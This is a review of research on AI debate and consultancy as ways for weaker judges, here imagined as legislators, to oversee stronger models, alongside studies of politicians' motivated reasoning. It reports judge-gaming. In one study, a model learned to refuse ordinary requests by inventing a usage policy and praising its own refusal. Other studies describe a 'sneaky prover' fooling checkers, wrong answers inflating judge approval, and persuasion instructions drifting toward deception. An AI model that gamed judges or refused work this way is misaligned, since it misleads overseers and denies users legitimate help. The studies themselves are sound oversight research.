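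The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the critic's role in 2026 without training any debaters. For each question, it had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and weaker open-weight models judged the results. It then imitated training with a method called best-of-*N*, which draws *N* texts at random and keeps the one that does best with the judge. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of ending up with the one in position *k* is

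(*k*/50)^*N* − ((*k* − 1)/50)^*N*

The best solution has a 2% chance of being selected when *N* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *N* is 10. The ranking is reversed for critiques, because a good critique lowers the proposer's score.

The 28 questions covered programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. The group chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in some attempts, but no more than 60%. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but be right less often. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but choosing the most effective critiques, instead of using them unselected, made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. A rebuttal round helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

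This seems to conflict with the DeepMind team's experience. In their preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic, which did not train alongside the proposer, did no better than training without an opponent. The difference may be that reinforcement learning applies stronger pressure. It can discover ways of arguing that a model would almost never produce at the start, while best-of-*N* can only choose among texts the model already writes. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the debate, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out small gains. No critic is certain to help, however. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate without training, found an advantage over consultancy in three of five pairings of models.

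An untrained critic would not have learned tricks from a training judge, but it might still be dishonest, since Arcadia's prompts forbade the critic to concede anything. One of the group's examples also shows that a winning critique can be factually wrong. The proposer had given a false formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a figure. For three points in a line, starting from the middle, the formula gives 6. In the critique that reduced the proposer's chance of winning to zero, the critic claimed the correct value was 4. It is actually 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other. The judge only had to decide whether the formula was wrong, and the critic was right about that, but a legislator in a live debate might go on to quote the incorrect value.

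### Better verdicts from trained debaters

The experiments so far mainly test whether debate improves the proposer's answers. Legislators in a live debate would instead need to reach better verdicts themselves after listening to trained debaters.

An earlier experiment measured this directly. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama3-8B to argue about short stories. Each debater defended one of two answers, one of which was always wrong. The judge was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates. It could read the debaters' speeches and the passages they quoted, but not the rest of the story.

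On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated earlier transcripts. Training also raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%. Models trained as consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

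This is a more hopeful picture of what a critic learns, and the setting partly explains it. The judge could see which quotations were genuine, so a debater gained from supplying real evidence and could not easily fake it. Refutation contributed little. The judge did just as well after a single round, in which neither side could answer the other. When it read two consultants' speeches side by side, it was right 75% of the time, against 77% for debate. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the judge benefited mostly from seeing the evidence for both answers. That would be useful to a committee, but it gives no assurance that members would reject a false cost estimate when the critic attacked it.

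### New questions, same judge

Developers usually test a trained system on questions it has not seen. Good results can show that the debaters have learned a general way of winning instead of memorising answers, but not whether it would work on another judge.

Kenton and colleagues found that when the proposer was rewarded according to known answers, it did much better on its training problems than on new ones. When the judge supplied the reward, with or without a critic, this gap was much smaller. The difference between the two training methods was larger when they used only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues infer that learning to convince, and exploit, a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning to do mathematics. They tentatively suggest that this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many different questions, while each kind of problem requires its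 own mathematical skills.

A debater that has found a weakness in its judge should still win on new questions when the same judge decides them. If the judge favours emphatic language about algebra, it probably favours it about geometry too. The debater's steady win rate would look like a robust skill, even though the skill might be useless before someone who dislikes emphasis.

The same distinction applies to *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, in which Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved written instructions on how to argue and left the models' weights unchanged. They began with 35 instructions in seven families, such as logic, authority and deception. In each of 20 rounds, they discarded the worse half and had a model write variations on the rest. In one version, an instruction survived by winning debates, and in the other by helping the judge find the correct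 answer.

Instructions selected for winning held up better on new questions in ten of twelve comparisons. The largest difference was 13.9 percentage points, for the smallest model, but that comparison used only three questions for selection and three for testing, so one question could change the result a lot. With 100 questions in each set, the results ranged from about 3 points in favour of selecting for winning to 1.6 points against it.

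Some of the instructions that carried over to new questions were dishonest. In one run that Reedi and colleagues describe in detail, logical argument led for most of the contest, but deception overtook it in the last two rounds. For this reason, they warn against optimising for persuasion alone. In every comparison, the debaters and judge came from the same model family, Qwen 2.5.

The other experiments have similar limits. Arcadia Alignment chose the best texts separately for each question, so it could not study whether a tactic spreads from one question to another. It used several judges, as did the concurrent mathematics experiment, but in both cases the researchers optimised the debaters afresh for each judge. This shows what debaters would have learned from a different judge, whereas legislators would meet debaters that had already finished training. Of these researchers, only Arnesen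 and colleagues had a second judge score debaters trained on the first, and that second judge was another OpenAI model.

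## Does behaviour learned before one judge carry over to another?

Researchers usually study this by optimising AI-written text for one judge and then showing it to another. In some experiments, the systems learned from the first judge's verdicts. In others, researchers only prompted the debaters, so the results can show whether two judges react differently to the same arguments, but not whether trained behaviour carries over to a new judge. The trained systems in the newest experiments had no opponent, which makes them more like consultants than debaters.

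### From a model judge to people

In 2024, two groups found that text optimised for a model could also help people. Both used models that are now well out of date. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about stories that the judge had not read. They prompted the debaters rather than training them, but optimised the arguments by having a debater draft several versions of a speech and a model pick the most persuasive. People who judged the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without a debate. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters also led judges to more accurate verdicts.

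Choosing arguments for their effect on a model made people more accurate, which is encouraging for a committee. But the setting helped, because the judge could see which quotations were genuine, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. The heat-pump debate offers no such check on how many buyers would have bought a heat pump without the grant, because no document records that number.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used known answers to train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions. In its helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then asked people to check the solutions in a short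 time. As training went on, people became better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at catching the sneaky ones.

So both skills carried over to human readers, whose judgments had not been used to set the reward. People in a hurry found solutions easier to check when a small model did, and they also missed errors that the model had missed. An adviser whom a committee assigns to argue the weaker side of the cost question is in much the same position as the sneaky prover, except that an opponent is there to object. The verifier also learned from known answers, which a judge of the subsidy would lack because nobody yet knows what the scheme will cost per tonne.

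### From one model judge to other models

A trick that works on one model can also work on models that took no part in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer everyday requests, without any debate. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as a reference judge and treated its scores from 0 to 9 as the measure of quality. Smaller judges learned to imitate those scores and then supplied the rewards for training.

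Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Models trained on them came close to the maximum score from their own judge, but the reference judge rated them lower and lower. Other small judges reasoned before scoring, which they had learned to do by copying the reference judge's written reasoning. Models trained on these judges scored highly with the reference judge as well.

The models' outputs show that this result came from a trick rather than from quality carrying over. A model built on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and praise its own refusal. When a user asked for 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. The researchers read 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to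 target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, though not for every model or every kind of request. GPT-4.1 judges a public benchmark called Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing pairs of answers. On creative writing, it preferred the Llama-based model to the benchmark's standard opponent about 90% of the time, which put the model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On the benchmark's harder prompts, it preferred the model only 39% of the time, though another Llama-based model, trained on a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 86%. Models built on two Qwen models did not do as well.

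Liu and colleagues also measured how often each small judge agreed with the reference judge on ordinary text, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The largest judge that scored without reasoning first reached 88, and a much smaller one that reasoned first reached 86. Yet of the two, only the smaller judge could be used to train models that kept the reference judge's approval. A parliament that compared its members' verdicts with the training judge's on a sample of ordinary debates could therefore be misled about how well that judge substitutes for its members.

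The behaviour seems to have carried over because the two judges reasoned alike. When the researchers left out the step in which the small judge copied the reference judge's reasoning, its agreement score barely changed (85.1 instead of 85.9), but the models trained on it no longer scored well with the reference judge. Legislators have not learned to reason from any model, and few would accept an invented policy as an excuse for a missing cost estimate, so crude tricks of this kind would probably fail before a committee. A plausible but wrong calculation is more worrying. Zhou (2026) studied this problem in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

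Zhou's model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without access to the correct ones, and learned from those verdicts. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by limiting how much the model could reason. Zhou then showed the model's answers to judges not used in training and recorded the share of wrong answers each one accepted.

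| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 48.0% | 56.8% |

Every judge became easier to fool, by 9 points for Llama and 25 for the model's own judge, the one used in training. Part of the advantage was therefore specific to that judge, but a good deal of it carried over to other judges. The wrong answers that judges newly accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic, and did not rely on formatting tricks.

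Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou formed a panel of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges that accepted an answer only if all three did. After training, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the mildest of three runs and 65% on average. In the mildest run, it accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if the judges had made their mistakes independently. When Zhou used the panel's approval as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once and became better at fooling a fourth judge that was not used in training.

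How far a judge's approval can run ahead of the truth depends on how often the system is right. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers it rejects. Then

approval − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am* ≤ 1 − *a*

With 20% accuracy, the gap could be at most 80 points, and Zhou measured about 74. When the model could reason at length, it got 84% right, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and Zhou measured about 9. An adviser whose cost estimates are nearly always correct therefore has little room to mislead anyone about costs. The danger is greatest on questions the system often gets wrong, which may well include forecasts of take-up and electricity prices.

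A judge that is good at the task can resist wrong answers by solving the problem first. When Zhou told the model's own judge to recompute each solution and reject it when unsure, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When Zhou had it write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. This judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own. In a similar test on programming tasks, writing an answer first made the weakest judge worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. Few legislators could work out a cost per tonne before the debate, so few could protect themselves this way.

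Zhou describes these findings as evidence about consultancy and expects debate to work differently, since an opponent can point out the error. The DeepMind experiment gives some support for that, because only the proposer without an opponent learned to impersonate the judge. Even without an opponent, only three of five runs produced the inflated approval when Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model.

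### When judges agree on the winner

When several judges pick the same winner, their agreement may suggest that the winner argued well in a way any judge would recognise. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) offers this kind of evidence from a setting close to a committee's work. Its system, DeepDebater, takes part in American policy debate, a school and college contest in which one team proposes a plan and the other argues that it would fail or do harm. DeepDebater consists of prompted language models that search more than three million pieces of evidence from past tournaments, and it was not trained on a judge's verdicts.

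The researchers ran 20 debates between DeepDebater and human-written cases. DeepDebater won 85% of them with Google's Gemini as judge. On the same transcripts, its win rate was 80% with Claude as judge and 83% with GPT-4.1. With only 20 debates, one changed verdict moves the rate by 5 points. The 83% figure cannot be a simple count of wins, because 83% of 20 is 16.6.

Similar win rates also don't establish that judges pick the same winners in individual debates. A judge that favours DeepDebater 85% of the time and another that favours it 80% of the time would agree on 71% of debates even if they decided independently (0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20). Roush and colleagues correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Compared with Gemini, Claude scored 0.75 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.89. These figures suggest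 that the three models mostly picked the same winners. The models may still have been wrong together, because the researchers did not check whether the winning side was right, and many policy resolutions have no agreed answer.

In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) had eleven prompted models debate each other on 50 exam questions. The questions had official answers, so it is possible to check whether the winner of a debate defended the official one. One debater defended the official answer. The other was told that this answer was wrong and had to propose and defend an alternative. GPT-4o judged without knowing which answer was official. The models swapped roles, and Cao and Zhao ranked them by total wins.

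The ranking was very consistent. If one model beat a second and the second beat a third, the first nearly always beat the third. Cao and Zhao also tried seven judges, from GPT-4o to the much smaller Mistral 7B, and concluded that even the weaker judges could reliably tell stronger debaters from weaker ones.

But the judges were recognising debating skill, and a skilled debater can win while defending the wrong answer. Each model took part in 1,000 debates and defended the official answer in 500 of them. DeepSeek V3 came first with 759 wins, so it must have won at least 259 debates while arguing for an answer that the exam marks as wrong. Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek in 50 debates and won only about 10% of them, so the judge chose the wrong answer in roughly 45. A panel that shared the judge's view of who debated better would have made the same mistakes.

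Knowing the answer was not enough to win debates either. Cao and Zhao trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions. This raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%, but it did worse in debates than the original model.

Debate training usually avoids such lopsided contests because both debaters are copies of the same model. A committee might face one, for example if a ministry and an opposition party each brought their own adviser. If members from every party agreed that the critic won the argument about the €167 figure, that would show that the critic was persuasive across party lines, but it would not establish whether the figure was correct.

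### People and models judging the same debates

Most verdicts in debate training come from models, so it matters whether people respond to debates as models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested both people and models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. For the human experiments, they recruited 507 participants online and divided them among five conditions.

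The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. A participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The participant then chose between two statements that were more specific, for example that the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic travel in the 1970s or that it had only funded research that led nowhere. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, and the participant chose between the specific statements again. In consultancy, there was only one copy, and participants could ask it questions.

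| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Consultancy, correct general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, mistaken general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. In consultancy, 16 people improved and 18 got worse, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger rise than in debate. A legislator who consulted a single adviser might likewise become more confident without being more likely to be right.

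Most of the benefit seems to have gone to people whose general belief was mistaken. They gained 24 points but were still wrong more often than right after the debate, and neither group's gain was significant on its own. The beliefs were also weak and concerned unfamiliar subjects. Carro and colleagues chose the topics partly because people would not already hold strong views on them, whereas politicians campaign on energy subsidies.

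The figure of 16 points may overstate the gain somewhat, because the people in that condition happened to start below 50%. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion. A group of 127 people improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, and a group of 105 from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was statistically significant. The three groups together, 324 people, rose from about 48% to 59%, which is still a useful gain of around 10 points.

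Legislators reach verdicts by voting, so the results for groups are relevant too. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant, but the members of each group never met or voted together.

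If three people are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is higher than *p* when *p* is above 50% and lower when it is below. The 324 people were right 59% of the time after debate, and for that level the formula gives 63%, very close to the observed figure. People with a mistaken general belief were right about 44% of the time after debate, for which the formula gives 41%. In groups where such people were the majority, the vote was right 41.7% of the time. A debate can therefore make every member of a committee more accurate, yet a majority vote can still be less accurate than its average member if most members started from the same mistake.

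Discussion added nothing measurable. When participants talked in small groups after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, though their confidence kept rising.

Debate affected the model judges quite differently from people, and the effect varied between models. It helped GPT-5.2, apparently hurt Claude Sonnet 4, and made little difference to GPT-4o and two Gemini models. Three small open-weight models all became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B dropping from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing.

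Some of the small models' errors came from the order of the speeches. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. The same model was the judge in one of the debate-training experiments on mathematics. If the proposer always opens, this bias would favour the same side every time, and the debaters would be trained on the biased verdicts.

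The researchers also instructed models to hold a correct or a mistaken general belief, to roughly imitate the human participants. Among models given a mistaken belief, accuracy after a debate fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with a mistaken belief improved from 20% to 44%. A developer who used one of these models to stand in for a sceptical legislator could therefore be wrong about whether debate makes the legislator more or less accurate. But the models may have just been following instructions, since they were prompted both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

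Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Before any debate, model judges without assigned beliefs answered about 80% of the questions correctly, while human judges were close to guessing. If this explanation is correct, the gap between human and model judges is partly due to a difference in knowledge, and legislators would benefit most from debate on subjects they know little about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains for people, who started from higher accuracy.

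None of these debaters had trained on any judge. They defended statements the researchers assigned, kept to a prescribed line of argument, and did not know what the judge believed. The results therefore show that people and models can reach different verdicts on the same arguments, which is one half of judge mismatch, but not how people would respond to debaters that had learned over thousands of debates what a model rewards.

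### Honesty, persistent habits or adaptation

Debaters facing a new judge might stay honest, keep the habits they learned in training, or adapt their claims to the new judge. Only experiments in which the training judge rewarded something wrong can show whether a debater is being honest or following habit.

| Evidence | How the system was prepared | Change of judge | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
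| Khan and colleagues | Prompted, with a model picking its arguments | Model to people | Honesty or persistent habits |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Trained, no opponent | Small model to people | Persistent habits, both helpful and deceptive |
| Liu and colleagues | Trained, no opponent | Model to other models | Persistent habits |
| Zhou | Trained, no opponent | Model to other models | Persistent habits |
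| Roush and colleagues | Prompted | Several models, same transcripts | None of the three |
| Cao and Zhao | Prompted | Several models | None of the three |
| Carro and colleagues | Prompted | People and models, same kind of debate | None of the three |

Evidence from trained systems suggests that learned behaviour tends to carry over. In Liu's and Zhou's experiments, the systems kept producing what had earned rewards even though it was useless or false, and other judges often rewarded it too. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover is the most hopeful case, because people found its correct solutions easier to check. But the same training method made the sneaky prover more deceptive, so the good result came from rewarding correct answers, and that is possible only where someone knows the correct answers.

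None of the systems in the table had a chance to adapt to their judges, so no result there is evidence against adaptation. Zhou gave the new judges answers the model had already written, and Roush and colleagues gave theirs finished transcripts. Carro and colleagues deliberately kept the judges' beliefs from the debaters. Advisers in a live debate would know they were addressing a committee, and could easily find out each member's party and past votes on energy.

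## What legislators' prior beliefs do to a debate

An honest debater can lose even when the judge makes no mistakes, because a good judge also considers what they knew before the debate.

### A judge who reasons perfectly

Suppose the €100 figure for the heat-pump subsidy is correct, and the debate produces evidence that is four times as likely to emerge if the figure is correct as if it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the judge's earlier odds by that ratio:

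odds after the debate = odds before the debate × 4

A committee member who started at 50% had odds of 1 to 1 and now has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A member who started at 10% had odds of 1 to 9 and now has odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. Both moved towards the truth by the right amount, but if each picks the answer they now think more probable, the second member picks the wrong side. When the evidence favours the truth by *L* to 1, the honest side wins only if the judge's prior for the true answer is above 1/(1 + *L*), which is 20% when *L* is 4.

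| Prior in the true claim | After a debate favouring it 4 to 1 | Evidence needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 49 to 1 |
| 10% | 31% | 9 to 1 |
| 20% | 50% | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | 80% | None |
| 90% | 97% | None |

A training judge who has never read the story under debate has little reason to start far from 50% confidence in either side. Debaters trained before such judges learn how much evidence it takes to persuade someone undecided, which is too little to persuade a legislator who starts at 10%.

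A legislator who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true may be right to be hard to persuade. If their priors are well calibrated, one in ten such claims is true, so they are right 90% of the time by rejecting them all. If they instead followed debates that point to the truth in 80% of cases, they would be right only 80% of the time. But if the opposition rates a set of claims at 10% and the governing party rates the same claims at 90%, at most one party can be well calibrated. At least one party therefore needs the debate, but its members seem to have the same reason to ignore it.

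A judge like this gives a poor training signal to a debater rewarded for winning. Before the member who starts at 10%, an honest proposer with evidence of 4 to 1 loses and scores −1. If the evidence had pointed the other way by the same ratio, the member would have dropped below 3% and given the same verdict. The false answer wins before this member unless the evidence for the true one exceeds 9 to 1, so a debater that can choose its own answer will learn to defend whatever the judge already believes.

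A sceptical judge can also encourage good behaviour. Two independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the truth 4 to 1, together favour it 16 to 1, which raises the member's probability from 10% to 64%. A debater that keeps losing with one piece therefore has a reason to look for a second. If there is no second piece, it can win only by overstating the first or changing sides. Scoring debaters on the judge's final probability instead of a verdict would give the honest proposer some credit for moving the member to 31% with one piece. But the proposer would still score −0.38, while its opponent would score 0.38 for defending the falsehood.

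### Misreading unwelcome evidence

Politicians sometimes misread evidence. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) tested this on Danish city councillors, who run local schools and other public services and often disagree about whether private firms should provide them. The researchers invited all 2,445 councillors in the country, and 954 took part.

In one experiment, each councillor saw a small table with the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two invented schools, and had to say which school performed better. The schools differed in size, so the answer required some arithmetic. One had satisfied 84% of parents and the other 75%. Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B, and others saw them labelled public and private.

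With neutral labels, about three quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. With the public and private labels, and in a similar experiment on road maintenance, 84% to 98% answered correctly among those whose views the table supported most strongly, compared with 38% to 61% among those whose views it contradicted most strongly. The effect of their views was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar pattern.

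More evidence did not help. In a third experiment, councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures on the success of rehabilitation after injuries, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one set to 50 points with five. Most of the growth came from supporters, who improved from 77% to 92%, while opponents hardly changed. The increase was statistically significant only for five sets, and only when the private provider did better. Still, more evidence would make a perfect judge easier to persuade, and it did not have that effect on councillors whose views it contradicted.

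Baekgaard and colleagues acknowledge that some councillors may have answered from what they already knew about public and private services, as a perfect judge might. They think this is less likely because the question was only about the figures shown, and because prior knowledge would not explain why prior views mattered more when there was more evidence.

Asking politicians to explain themselves increased the bias from their prior beliefs. Christensen and Moynihan (2024) gave councillors and members of the public a similar table about elder care. They told some participants that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. The table below gives the estimated chance of a correct answer for people whose views the evidence most strongly supported or contradicted.

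| Group | Evidence supports their views | Evidence contradicts their views |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no explanation required | 92% | 57% |
| Politicians, explanation required | 98% | 44% |
| Public, no explanation required | 83% | 32% |
| Public, explanation required | 81% | 47% |

Having to explain their answers seemed to make the public less biased, though that result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .09), but it made politicians more biased. Laziness does not explain this, because people who had to justify an answer in a separate experiment spent 21% longer looking at the evidence. The increase in bias came from councillors who had been in office for at least five years. When the figures went against their views, they tended to argue about other things, such as fairness or staff training. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn to defend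 their positions on the job, but this part of their analysis was exploratory.

A committee member who has to explain a decision on the subsidy might therefore listen closely to both advisers and come away mainly with better arguments for their original view. But the two Danish studies do not independently confirm each other, since they surveyed the same population of councillors in the same weeks of 2014.

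A later replication found a much weaker effect in people who advise politicians. Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, repeated the Danish design with 438 unelected officials of the Flemish government. About 11% misread the table when it had neutral labels, about 11% when the private provider did better, and 5.5% when the public one did, but these differences were not statistically significant. Only one of the comparisons involving officials' own views suggested a bias against private providers. Telling officials that politicians were very interested in their advice made no difference. A committee's research staff might so judge a debate more evenly than its members, although other work that Migchelbrink and colleagues review found officials about as biased as local politicians.

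### Leanings that have nothing to do with the facts

Members can also favour one side for reasons unrelated to the cost per tonne. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision problems as ordinary citizens. The study covered hundreds of legislators, interviewed face to face, and thousands of citizens, according to the University of Toronto's *This fallacy may explain why U.S. Republicans have made some unpopular decisions*.

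The politicians were more inclined than citizens to continue a programme because it had already cost money. They were also more likely to stick with whichever plan the researchers presented as the status quo. In Canada, 76% of politicians did so, compared with 60% of citizens. In Israel, the figures were 68% and 64%, but that gap is too small to establish a difference with so few politicians. The risks politicians would take also depended on whether a question described outcomes as gains or losses. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2018) found this framing effect again among 440 local politicians in the United States.

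If the heat-pump subsidy has already cost €200 million, the committee may start out favouring the adviser who argues for keeping it, while a paid reader with no connection to the scheme might not.

Legislators will also have opinions about AI advisers themselves. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports experiments in which German citizens' attitudes towards AI biased how they read evidence about its use in municipal services, self-driving cars and predicting reoffending. That evidence was about AI rather than supplied by it, but distrust could easily affect how people read both. Suppose a member thinks a sound debate would point to the truth 80% of the time, but that there is an even chance an AI debate is worthless and does so only half the time. On average, they expect an AI debate to be right 65% of the time. Evidence that would otherwise favour the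 truth 4 to 1 now favours it less than 2 to 1, so the honest side wins only if the member's prior for its position is above 35%, instead of 20%. If the distrust is justified, this member has made no error either.

### When politicians change their minds

In other experiments, politicians responded to evidence they might have been expected to reject. In a 2022 survey of local and state policymakers in the United States, Lee presented expert findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Respondents shifted their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whichever party it favoured. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reproduced the results almost perfectly from Lee's published code. This confirms the calculations but does not test the effect on other politicians.

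Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports a separate experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Officials saw evidence on policies that included rent control and cash assistance, which liberals tend to favour, and stand-your-ground laws, which conservatives tend to favour. The evidence was either strong, drawn from several large studies, or weak, such as a news story about one small programme. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence had almost no effect. Ideology affected how officials rated the evidence on some policies, and conservatives, for example, found even strong evidence on cash assistance less convincing.

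These results are compatible with the Danish ones. An official can move one point on a seven-point scale and still oppose the policy, just as a perfect judge can move from 10% to 31% and still reject a true claim. The tasks also differed. The American officials read researchers' conclusions, whereas the Danish councillors had to work out the conclusion from raw numbers and could easily stop at a first impression that suited them.

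A debate might help with that second problem, because an honest adviser can do the arithmetic aloud. If the table shows that 84% of parents are satisfied with one school and 75% with the other, the adviser can give those percentages and explain why the raw numbers mislead. But the other adviser can then argue that parents' satisfaction is a poor measure of a school, or that the two schools serve different families. Experienced councillors had to come up with such objections themselves, whereas in a debate one of the advisers would supply them.

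### Debates before judges with known beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either side. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended an answer chosen at random. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

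| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for mainstream judges, who already accepted the scientific consensus, and for sceptics. The paper's summary reports an advantage of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, in which judges heard from a single adviser. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

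Sceptics were also right about 60% of the time before hearing any AI argument, almost as often as the mainstream group, so their general views had evidently not misled them much on these claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a legislator whose general view makes them wrong on most of the questions in dispute.

Confidence in the specific answer mattered more. Rahman and colleagues report judges' final accuracy and how often those at each confidence level corrected a wrong answer or abandoned a right one, so each group's gain from debate can be calculated. Judges who started with low confidence (up to 40 on a 100-point scale) gained about 20 points of accuracy. Those with moderate confidence gained about 11, and those with confidence above 70 gained only about 1. A third of the highly confident judges who were wrong changed to the right answer, but some who had been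 right changed to the wrong one. This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, and it is discouraging for debates before politicians with firm opinions.

The same experiment shows how an opposing debater affects judges' willingness to change their minds. The figures below are for mainstream judges. The consultancy column covers sessions in which the single adviser argued against the judge's first answer, and the debate column is derived from the published results.

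| Change of answer | Debate | One adviser who disagrees with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right | 43% | 78% |
| Right at first, then wrong | 13% | 61% |

A single adviser changed most judges' minds, almost as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, far fewer judges changed their answers, but those who were wrong changed more than three times as often as those who were right. The opponent gave judges reasons to keep mistaken beliefs, but it protected correct beliefs much better.

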